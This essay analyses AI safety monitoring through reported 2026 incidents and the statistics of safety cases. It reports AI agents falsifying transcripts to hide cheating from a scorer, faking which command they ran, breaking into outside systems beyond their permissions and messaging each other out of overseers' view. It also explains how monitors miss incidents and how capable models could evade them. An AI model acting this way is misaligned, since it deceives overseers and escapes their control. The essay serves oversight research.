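Suppose that a company's monitor runs on 70% of incidents (c = 0.7) and detects 95% of those (r = 0.95), and that the company acts on 80% of the resulting alarms (a = 0.8). The company then stops only 53% of incidents. Improving the recall to 99% would raise this to 55%. Acting on every alarm instead would raise it to 67%, and running the monitor everywhere would raise it to 76%. A developer that reports only its monitor's recall on planted cases leaves out c and a, the two factors with the most room for improvement in this example.

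A lack of monitoring explains much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors and Anthropic's usual monitoring were off during the tests in question. The 27 June alert is the clearest case of an alarm that did not get an adequate response. OpenAI responded better on 5 July because it repaired the server, but it treated the event as a security fault in one machine and did not address the agents' behaviour.

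The cybersecurity tool may have missed the Hugging Face breach. It flagged activity on 27 June and 19 July, so it was probably running in between. But if nobody had set it up to examine the traffic the agents used, it was effectively absent for this incident, and a better detection rule wouldn't help because the tool still wouldn't receive the data.

None of these cases clearly involves a running chain-of-thought monitor that missed serious misbehaviour. This is only weak evidence that such monitors have good recall, because misbehaviour that a monitor misses is the least likely to be recorded.

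Each of the three failures also needs a different test. To find workloads without a monitor, a company can list every place where its agents run and launch an obvious planted case in each. Realistic planted cases can measure recall. An unannounced drill shows whether staff respond, but only if it continues until somebody stops the run. OpenAI is adding automatic probes that regularly check whether its controls work, which could cover at least the first failure.

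### Agents that change their own records

Investigators at Salem could rely on the computer printout because the broken circuit breakers could not alter it. OpenAI's agents, however, tried to alter their records. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they put a lot of effort into hiding the evidence.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents had developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another. The falsifications were small tests that were easy to spot. Greenblatt adds that agents changed some action logs they could access, but that the investigators did not see them change the underlying source of the transcripts.

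OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is compatible with METR's finding if OpenAI means that the stored logs remained intact. But an intact log can still contain a false output, which would mislead a monitor that reads only commands and outputs.

The agents' chain of thought revealed the falsification because they wrote openly about it. They were also trying to fool an automatic scorer, and both investigations found little sign that they wanted to deceive people. A monitor that depends on agents writing openly about what they are doing could do much worse with a model like Astra, which often writes little or no reasoning.

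The investigators' results have limits too. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for the investigation and limited the period it covered. The investigators therefore didn't examine how staff handled the sighting in May or the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI is the only source of information about these.

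### What routine monitoring could add

Most monitoring never makes the news. OpenAI, for example, monitors most of the ordinary work its coding agents do for staff each day. The records from this monitoring could be more informative than a few dramatic incidents because they include the occasions when nothing went badly wrong.

The most useful figure would be how many incidents staff reported on their own initiative, and how many of those the monitor had already flagged. As with the two lists of incidents earlier, this would give a rough estimate of the monitor's recall. OpenAI's August accounts don't include this figure. The team's observation in May would be one such staff report, but nobody can tell whether it counts as a miss without knowing whether a monitor was running there.

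Even a perfect result for coding agents would have been weak evidence about the July incident. Most of the tasks coding agents work on are possible, and staff read the results. In ExploitGym, however, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were also allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's public products permit, and OpenAI found that longer reasoning made them more likely to join the message board. The tests without a chain-of-thought monitor therefore had more of the conditions that lead to misbehaviour, so a monitor can cover a large share of total activity but only a small share of incidents.

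### Why these cases give no failure rate

The public cases don't establish a failure rate for monitors because they show neither how many times monitors failed nor how many times they were needed. It isn't even clear how to count the Hugging Face breach. The 700 agents that took part all went unnoticed for the same reason, so the breach is closer to a single common cause failure than to 700 separate misses.

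The number of demands is also unknown. If a monitor flags an agent after two minutes and an engineer stops the run, no other company is affected and there is usually no public report. Some serious incidents also stay private. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

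Anyone who counted incidents at the end of July would also have missed others. OpenAI did not learn until August that a Medicare portal had been accessed on 18 June. A May incident in a test of Google's Gemini was confirmed in September, and OpenAI had another incident in a training run on 20 September.

Anthropic's search comes closest to giving a proper rate, because it counted both incidents and runs. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. Counting the six affected runs separately would make the estimate look more precise than it is, because four of them involved the same mistake in the same scenario. No monitor was running, so the rate measures how often Claude broke into real systems under those conditions, not how often monitors fail.

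According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. To improve how this information is collected, it now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. To calculate how often monitors fail, researchers would also need the logs to show which monitor was running during each incident and whether it raised an alarm before anyone else noticed.

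### If the monitor had caught it

If OpenAI's monitor had been running in July and had stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face, that would have been good news, but weaker evidence about the next model than it might seem.

For example, if a monitor's recall is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, its expected recall is 60%. If it then catches one real incident, the chance that its recall is 90% rises to 75%, and its expected recall also rises to 75%. If the company then replaces the model, and there is an even chance that the change makes the old result irrelevant, the expected recall for the new model is 67.5%, which is only half of the 15-point gain from the incident added to the original 60%.

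The alarms that went off in 2026 also depended on the agents being easy to notice. The agents scanned the network, crashed a server and used credentials in unusual ways, and they rarely tried to hide from people. A more skilful model might reach the same goal with fewer visible steps.

Evidence about the other two factors, c and a, carries over better to new models. If a test has no monitor, it will still have none when a new model takes it, and the same on-call staff may again decide that an alert needs no action. The incidents are therefore more useful for correcting c and a than for estimating r. A company can check these corrections before its next model, for example by running a drill to see whether its responders pause a run after 30 minutes.

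## How should separate pieces of indirect evidence be combined?

A company that relies on a monitor usually has several kinds of evidence for it, none of them sufficient alone. Take a company whose coding agents work on its own software. Its monitor reads what the agents do and write, and should raise an alarm at serious unauthorised actions, such as copying passwords. The company has four pieces of evidence (all numbers in this example are illustrative):

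- Live tests of the alert path: blatant planted cases set off an alert in the workloads that make up 95% of the agents' work. In 18 of 20 unannounced drills, engineers stopped the agent in time.
- Planted cases: the monitor caught 92 of 100 realistic cases produced with the current model.
- Results from the previous model: the same monitor caught 380 of 400 such cases.
- Real incidents: staff found four without the monitor's help, and the monitor had flagged all four.

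The easiest way to combine the last three pieces of evidence is to add them up, which gives 476 of 504 cases, or 94%. But four fifths of those cases come from a model the company no longer uses. If the monitor had caught only 80 of the 100 cases from the current model, the total would still be 92%, barely reflecting the drop. The sum also leaves out the alert-path tests, because they measure something different. Before combining anything, the company has to write down what each piece is evidence for.

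### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is the usual place to write down how separate pieces of evidence combine. The definition of a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the context of deployment. That context limits the claim, so a case for a model used as a coding agent doesn't cover the same model in a hacking test.

Engineers in the rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical, oil and defence industries use safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). They often draw the argument as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. This and similar notations build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work in the 1950s. Toulmin held that an argument needs a reason why this kind of evidence supports this kind of claim, and that it should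 state the conditions under which that reason fails, which safety engineers call defeaters.

According to Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, building a typical safety argument involves splitting the overall claim by hazard, defining what "adequately addressed" means for each hazard, and then identifying the evidence. They add that both the evidence and the argument will usually be imperfect.

The company in the example might claim that it stops at least half of its agents' serious unauthorised actions before they do lasting harm. This depends on the three factors from the previous section: the monitor's reach (c), its recall (r) and the share of flagged incidents that staff stop in time (a). The link for r could look like this:

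| Part of the argument | In the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor flags at least 86% of serious unauthorised actions |
| Evidence | It caught 92 of 100 planted cases |
| Why the evidence supports the claim | The planted cases resemble real ones in everything the monitor reacts to |
| Defeaters | Agents write less about their plans in real work; the model recognised the tests; developers tuned the monitor on these cases |

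The last row is useful after the company has approved the case. If someone notices that the agents' written reasoning has halved in length, the row shows which claim to reopen, even if the recall figure in the file hasn't changed.

### Some doubts add and others multiply

The overall claim needs all three factors, so doubts about them add up. The 86% is the 95% lower bound for 92 successes in 100. For 18 successful drills in 20, the corresponding bound is only 72%. If incidents are spread evenly over the agents' work, c is 0.95, and the company can claim to stop

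0.95 × 0.86 × 0.72 ≈ 59%

of incidents. Each of the two bounds carries 5% doubt, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The best estimate is much higher, at 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90, or 79%. Most of the gap comes from the small number of drills. Twenty more drills with the same success rate would raise the 59% to 64%, while a hundred more planted cases would raise it only to 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a general method for calculating confidence from the way a safety case divides its claims.

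Two arguments for the same claim should support it better than a single argument, because one can hold if the other fails. Suppose either argument would establish the claim if it were sound, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. If these chances are independent, the chance that both arguments are unsound is only 1%.

Now suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points come from an assumption that both arguments share, for example that the company's written definition of an unauthorised action is complete. If the definition is wrong, both arguments fail. If it is right, each has a remaining chance of failure of 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. The chance that both fail is then

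0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 8%

The second argument was supposed to cut the doubt by 90% but cut it by only 20%. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare using diverse arguments to building several different versions of a system. Arguments written in one company can easily share mistakes, just as programs written by separate teams can.

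A shared starting opinion has a similar effect. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident before seeing any evidence, and either of two test results would raise this to 90%. The odds go from 4:1 to 9:1, so each result multiplies them by 2.25. If the results are independent, together they raise the odds to about 20:1, which leaves 4.7% doubt rather than the 1% found by multiplying the two 10% doubts. An assessor who started at 50% and reached 90% with either result would end with 1.2% doubt, because the confidence came from the tests rather than the starting opinion.

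### When a successful proof lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a safety system whose probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be below 10⁻³. Two lines of argument, which they call legs, support the claim that the system meets this requirement. In the first, the system handles a long series of test demands without a failure, and a test oracle judges each response. In the second, engineers verify that the program meets its specification. A British defence standard had suggested a similar pair, proof of correctness and statistical testing.

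The first leg fails if the oracle is wrong, and the second fails if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright expect doubts about the two to go together, since people who misunderstand what the system should do may also misjudge its responses. They described the whole argument with a Bayesian network, a model of which uncertain quantities directly affect which others. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt remaining after the first by two-thirds. In other cases, adding a completely successful second leg increased the doubt.

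This can happen because passing verification can be evidence that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the pessimistic assumption that every program passes verification against a wrong specification. If the specification is right, a program with any fault will usually fail verification, even if the fault shows up so rarely that the program easily meets its target.

The following table applies a simplified version of their model to 1,000 imaginary programs that all passed the first leg's test. Verification makes no mistakes here if the specification is right. The last two columns differ only in how many of the good programs are completely free of faults.

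| | Passed the test | Also verified, if 80% of good programs are faultless | Also verified, if 10% are faultless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right specification, meets target | 930 | 744 | 93 |
| Right specification, misses target | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong specification, meets target | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong specification, misses target | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Doubt about the target | 5.0% | 2.6% | 15.0% |

In both cases, verification removes the 30 bad programs with a right specification. If faultless programs are rare, it also removes most of the good programs with a right specification, while all 40 programs with a wrong specification pass. A program that passes is then much more likely to have a wrong specification than it was before verification, and half of the programs with a wrong specification miss the target. With these numbers, passing verification lowers confidence in a program if fewer than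 about 39% of the good programs with a right specification are faultless.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. If it does, the engineers should check the specification, because skipping the proof would leave the 40 doubtful programs undetected. The long failure-free test records discussed earlier could lower confidence for much the same reason, because they made it more likely that the oracle was faulty.

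The coding-agent company could face the same problem. Suppose its monitor had caught all 100 planted cases, including some so subtle that experienced staff had missed them. The monitor might be excellent, or something in the cases might give them away, such as a file name that appears only in tests. If the same team produced the 400 earlier cases with the same software, the perfect score would also be a reason to distrust the 380 successes from the previous model.

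### Monitoring as evidence about an AI system

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the reports that AI companies write about models they use internally. The guide divides the safety argument into three parts. A model can cause deliberate harm only if it has the means (the necessary abilities), a motive (a tendency to do harm), and an opportunity. Monitoring, like access controls, belongs under opportunity, because it should detect a harmful action before it succeeds.

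Delaney and colleagues think arguments from monitoring are strongest when the company regularly validates them with adversarial tests, because safeguards can fail in unforeseen ways. They recommend two kinds of test. In a control evaluation, testers give a model a harmful goal and let it try to get past the complete set of safeguards. In the second kind, testers train a model to sabotage or deceive, then check whether the safeguards detect it. The share of attempts that get through directly measures how much opportunity remains.

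The 100 planted cases in the example would not count as adversarial if the agents had carried out a harmful task without trying to hide it. Suppose the company repeats the test, but tells the agents about the monitor and asks them to evade it, and recall drops from 92% to 60%. With the other best estimates unchanged, the company would stop 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 51%, of such attempts, which is barely above its claim of one half before allowing for the small samples.

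According to Delaney and colleagues, the argument becomes much harder to maintain once models exceed human abilities in relevant fields, especially software engineering and cybersecurity. Such models may find and exploit weaknesses in the systems meant to constrain them. According to the guide, arguments from motive are likely to become the most important in the long run, although models sometimes fake good behaviour.

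The arguments from means, motive and opportunity all assume that the model's abilities are limited. A more capable model can do more damage, and it may also be better at evading the monitor and at recognising tests of its motives and behaving well in them. One improvement in ability can therefore weaken all three arguments at once. A company that multiplies low probabilities of means, motive and opportunity as if they were independent will underestimate its risk, as engineers do when they ignore common cause failures.

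Under the guide, the company should report what its monitors look for, how often they run, who reads the results, what share of known bad behaviour they flag and how often they raise false alarms. It should also present the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion. If the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased since the last report, or a significant unforeseen incident occurs, the company must update its safety case within 14 days. Otherwise it reports every three months.

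Delaney and colleagues let companies refer to recent expensive evaluations instead of repeating them, if the results are still valid. Adding one tool or fixing a bug doesn't require a new case, but they warn that many small changes can add up to a notably riskier system. A list of defeaters is therefore essential, because without one nobody can tell which small change invalidated which result.

The guide's standard for acceptable risk is more questionable. Under this standard, internal use is acceptable if it is not meaningfully riskier than publicly available AI systems, even if the risk is not low. If public models are badly monitored, a mediocre internal monitor can meet the standard.

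### What OpenAI proposed for training runs

On 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

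The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines. Several of them concern monitoring, and they support different parts of the argument:

| Guideline | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Live monitoring with high recall | The monitor recognises misbehaviour (r) |
| An alert that pages a person on call and automatically pauses the run | Somebody or something acts in time (a) |
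| Agent transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite | Investigators can trust the record |
| Automated graders that can't see a model's reasoning | The reasoning remains informative for the monitor |
| Tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress | Test results apply to real behaviour |

The automatic pause may be the most valuable item. Responders let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, and a pause would at least have given them time to find out what the agents were doing. The last two guidelines protect assumptions that much of the other evidence relies on, so they could be more useful than another thousand planted cases. The claim of "high recall" can't be checked without a figure and a description of the test cases.

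The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment of a finished model, so the company in the example could not use them as a complete template. By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers.

The checks in OpenAI's monitoring system could also share a blind spot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the first layer scans a model's internal activity and a second model reviews whatever that layer flags. A random 5% of the activity the first layer clears also goes to further review, so each miss found in this sample represents about 20 in total. But if the reviewer overlooks the same kinds of cases as the first layer, the sample won't reveal them. Frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal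 coding agents skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewer, so the sample can't be used to estimate what the reviewer misses there.

### Outside reviews of the evidence

OpenAI discovered that automated graders could read the chain of thought of some recent models during part of their training, and that the graders' scores influenced the reward. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, which would make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. OpenAI presented evidence that the accident had not damaged monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. An outside reviewer can notice assumptions that everyone inside a company takes for granted, and the review examines one of them.

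Every result from a monitor that reads reasoning depends on the assumption the review examines, although the review doesn't assess a complete risk report. Anthropic is affected as well as OpenAI. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chain of thought, involving Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A broader review began in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. Two of these are that the monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards, and that no model has made such an attempt during internal use. The second of these depends heavily on the first, because a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them.

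OpenAI will give Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, as well as tools for independent tests. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of organisations but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

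### The four pieces side by side

The company in the example can now describe each piece of evidence in terms of what it supports and how it could fail:

| Evidence | What it covers | What it shares with the others | When it expires | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert-path tests | Whether the monitor is connected and staff act (c and a) | The logs that the monitor also needs in real incidents | After a week, or when the logs, alert software or on-call team change | Staff knew about the drills, or the cases skipped the logging |
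| Planted cases, current model | Recall (r) for actions the testers thought of | The definition of an unauthorised action; agents that write about their plans | With the next model or monitor, and after three months at the latest | The model recognised the tests, or developers tuned the monitor on them |
| Planted cases, previous model | A baseline that helps to reveal changes | The testers, definition and style of the current planted cases | Once the current model has results of its own, except as a baseline | The old and new cases differ too much to compare |
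| Real incidents | Recall for real misbehaviour that staff can notice | The definition; visible signs that help both staff and the monitor | With the next model or monitor | Staff followed up an alert, or developers used the incidents to improve the monitor |

The expiry dates apply only to evidence that the monitor works. If the monitor misses a real incident, the miss remains relevant until someone has fixed the cause and tested the fix.

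The previous model's 400 test cases no longer count toward the estimate of recall and serve only to check whether recall has declined. It went from 95% to 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign of a large decline. This makes less use of the old cases than pooling them with the new ones, but pooling would have hidden a decline.

The real incidents are harder to weigh. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agents' reasoning is much less informative in real work than in the planted cases, and that recall would then be 40%. In that case the company would stop only 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90, or 34%, of incidents, and its claim to stop half of them would be false. More planted cases of the same kind can't reduce this doubt, because they all rely on the assumption that the agents' reasoning is about as informative in real work.

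Four real incidents could greatly reduce the doubt about the assumption. If the incidents are typical, the monitor would have a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of catching all four when the assumption holds and a 2.6% chance (0.40⁴) when it fails. Catching all four would then lower the doubt from 10% to 0.4%. But staff may have found these four only because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. In that case, the monitor would probably have caught them whether or not the assumption holds, and the doubt stays at 10%. Deciding between these readings requires finding out how staff found each incident.

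Business Today reports that, in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model that had reached the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This real event is good evidence about the alert path but not about recall, because the monitor itself found it. OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. That judgement depends on how the company defines severity, just as the planted cases in the example depend on a definition of unauthorised actions.

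If the company can't determine how typical its four incidents were, it can make the claim depend less on the agents' reasoning. Suppose it adds a second monitor that reads only actions and catches 80% of incidents, no matter how little the agents write. Even if the reasoning turns out to be uninformative, the company would stop at least 68% of incidents (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90), and its best estimate would remain above one half.

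Both monitors would still use the same definition of an unauthorised action. If that definition doesn't include agents leaving messages for each other on a package server, neither monitor will flag the messages, and the planted cases won't reveal the gap. The company could ask outsiders who haven't read the definition to write some of the test cases.
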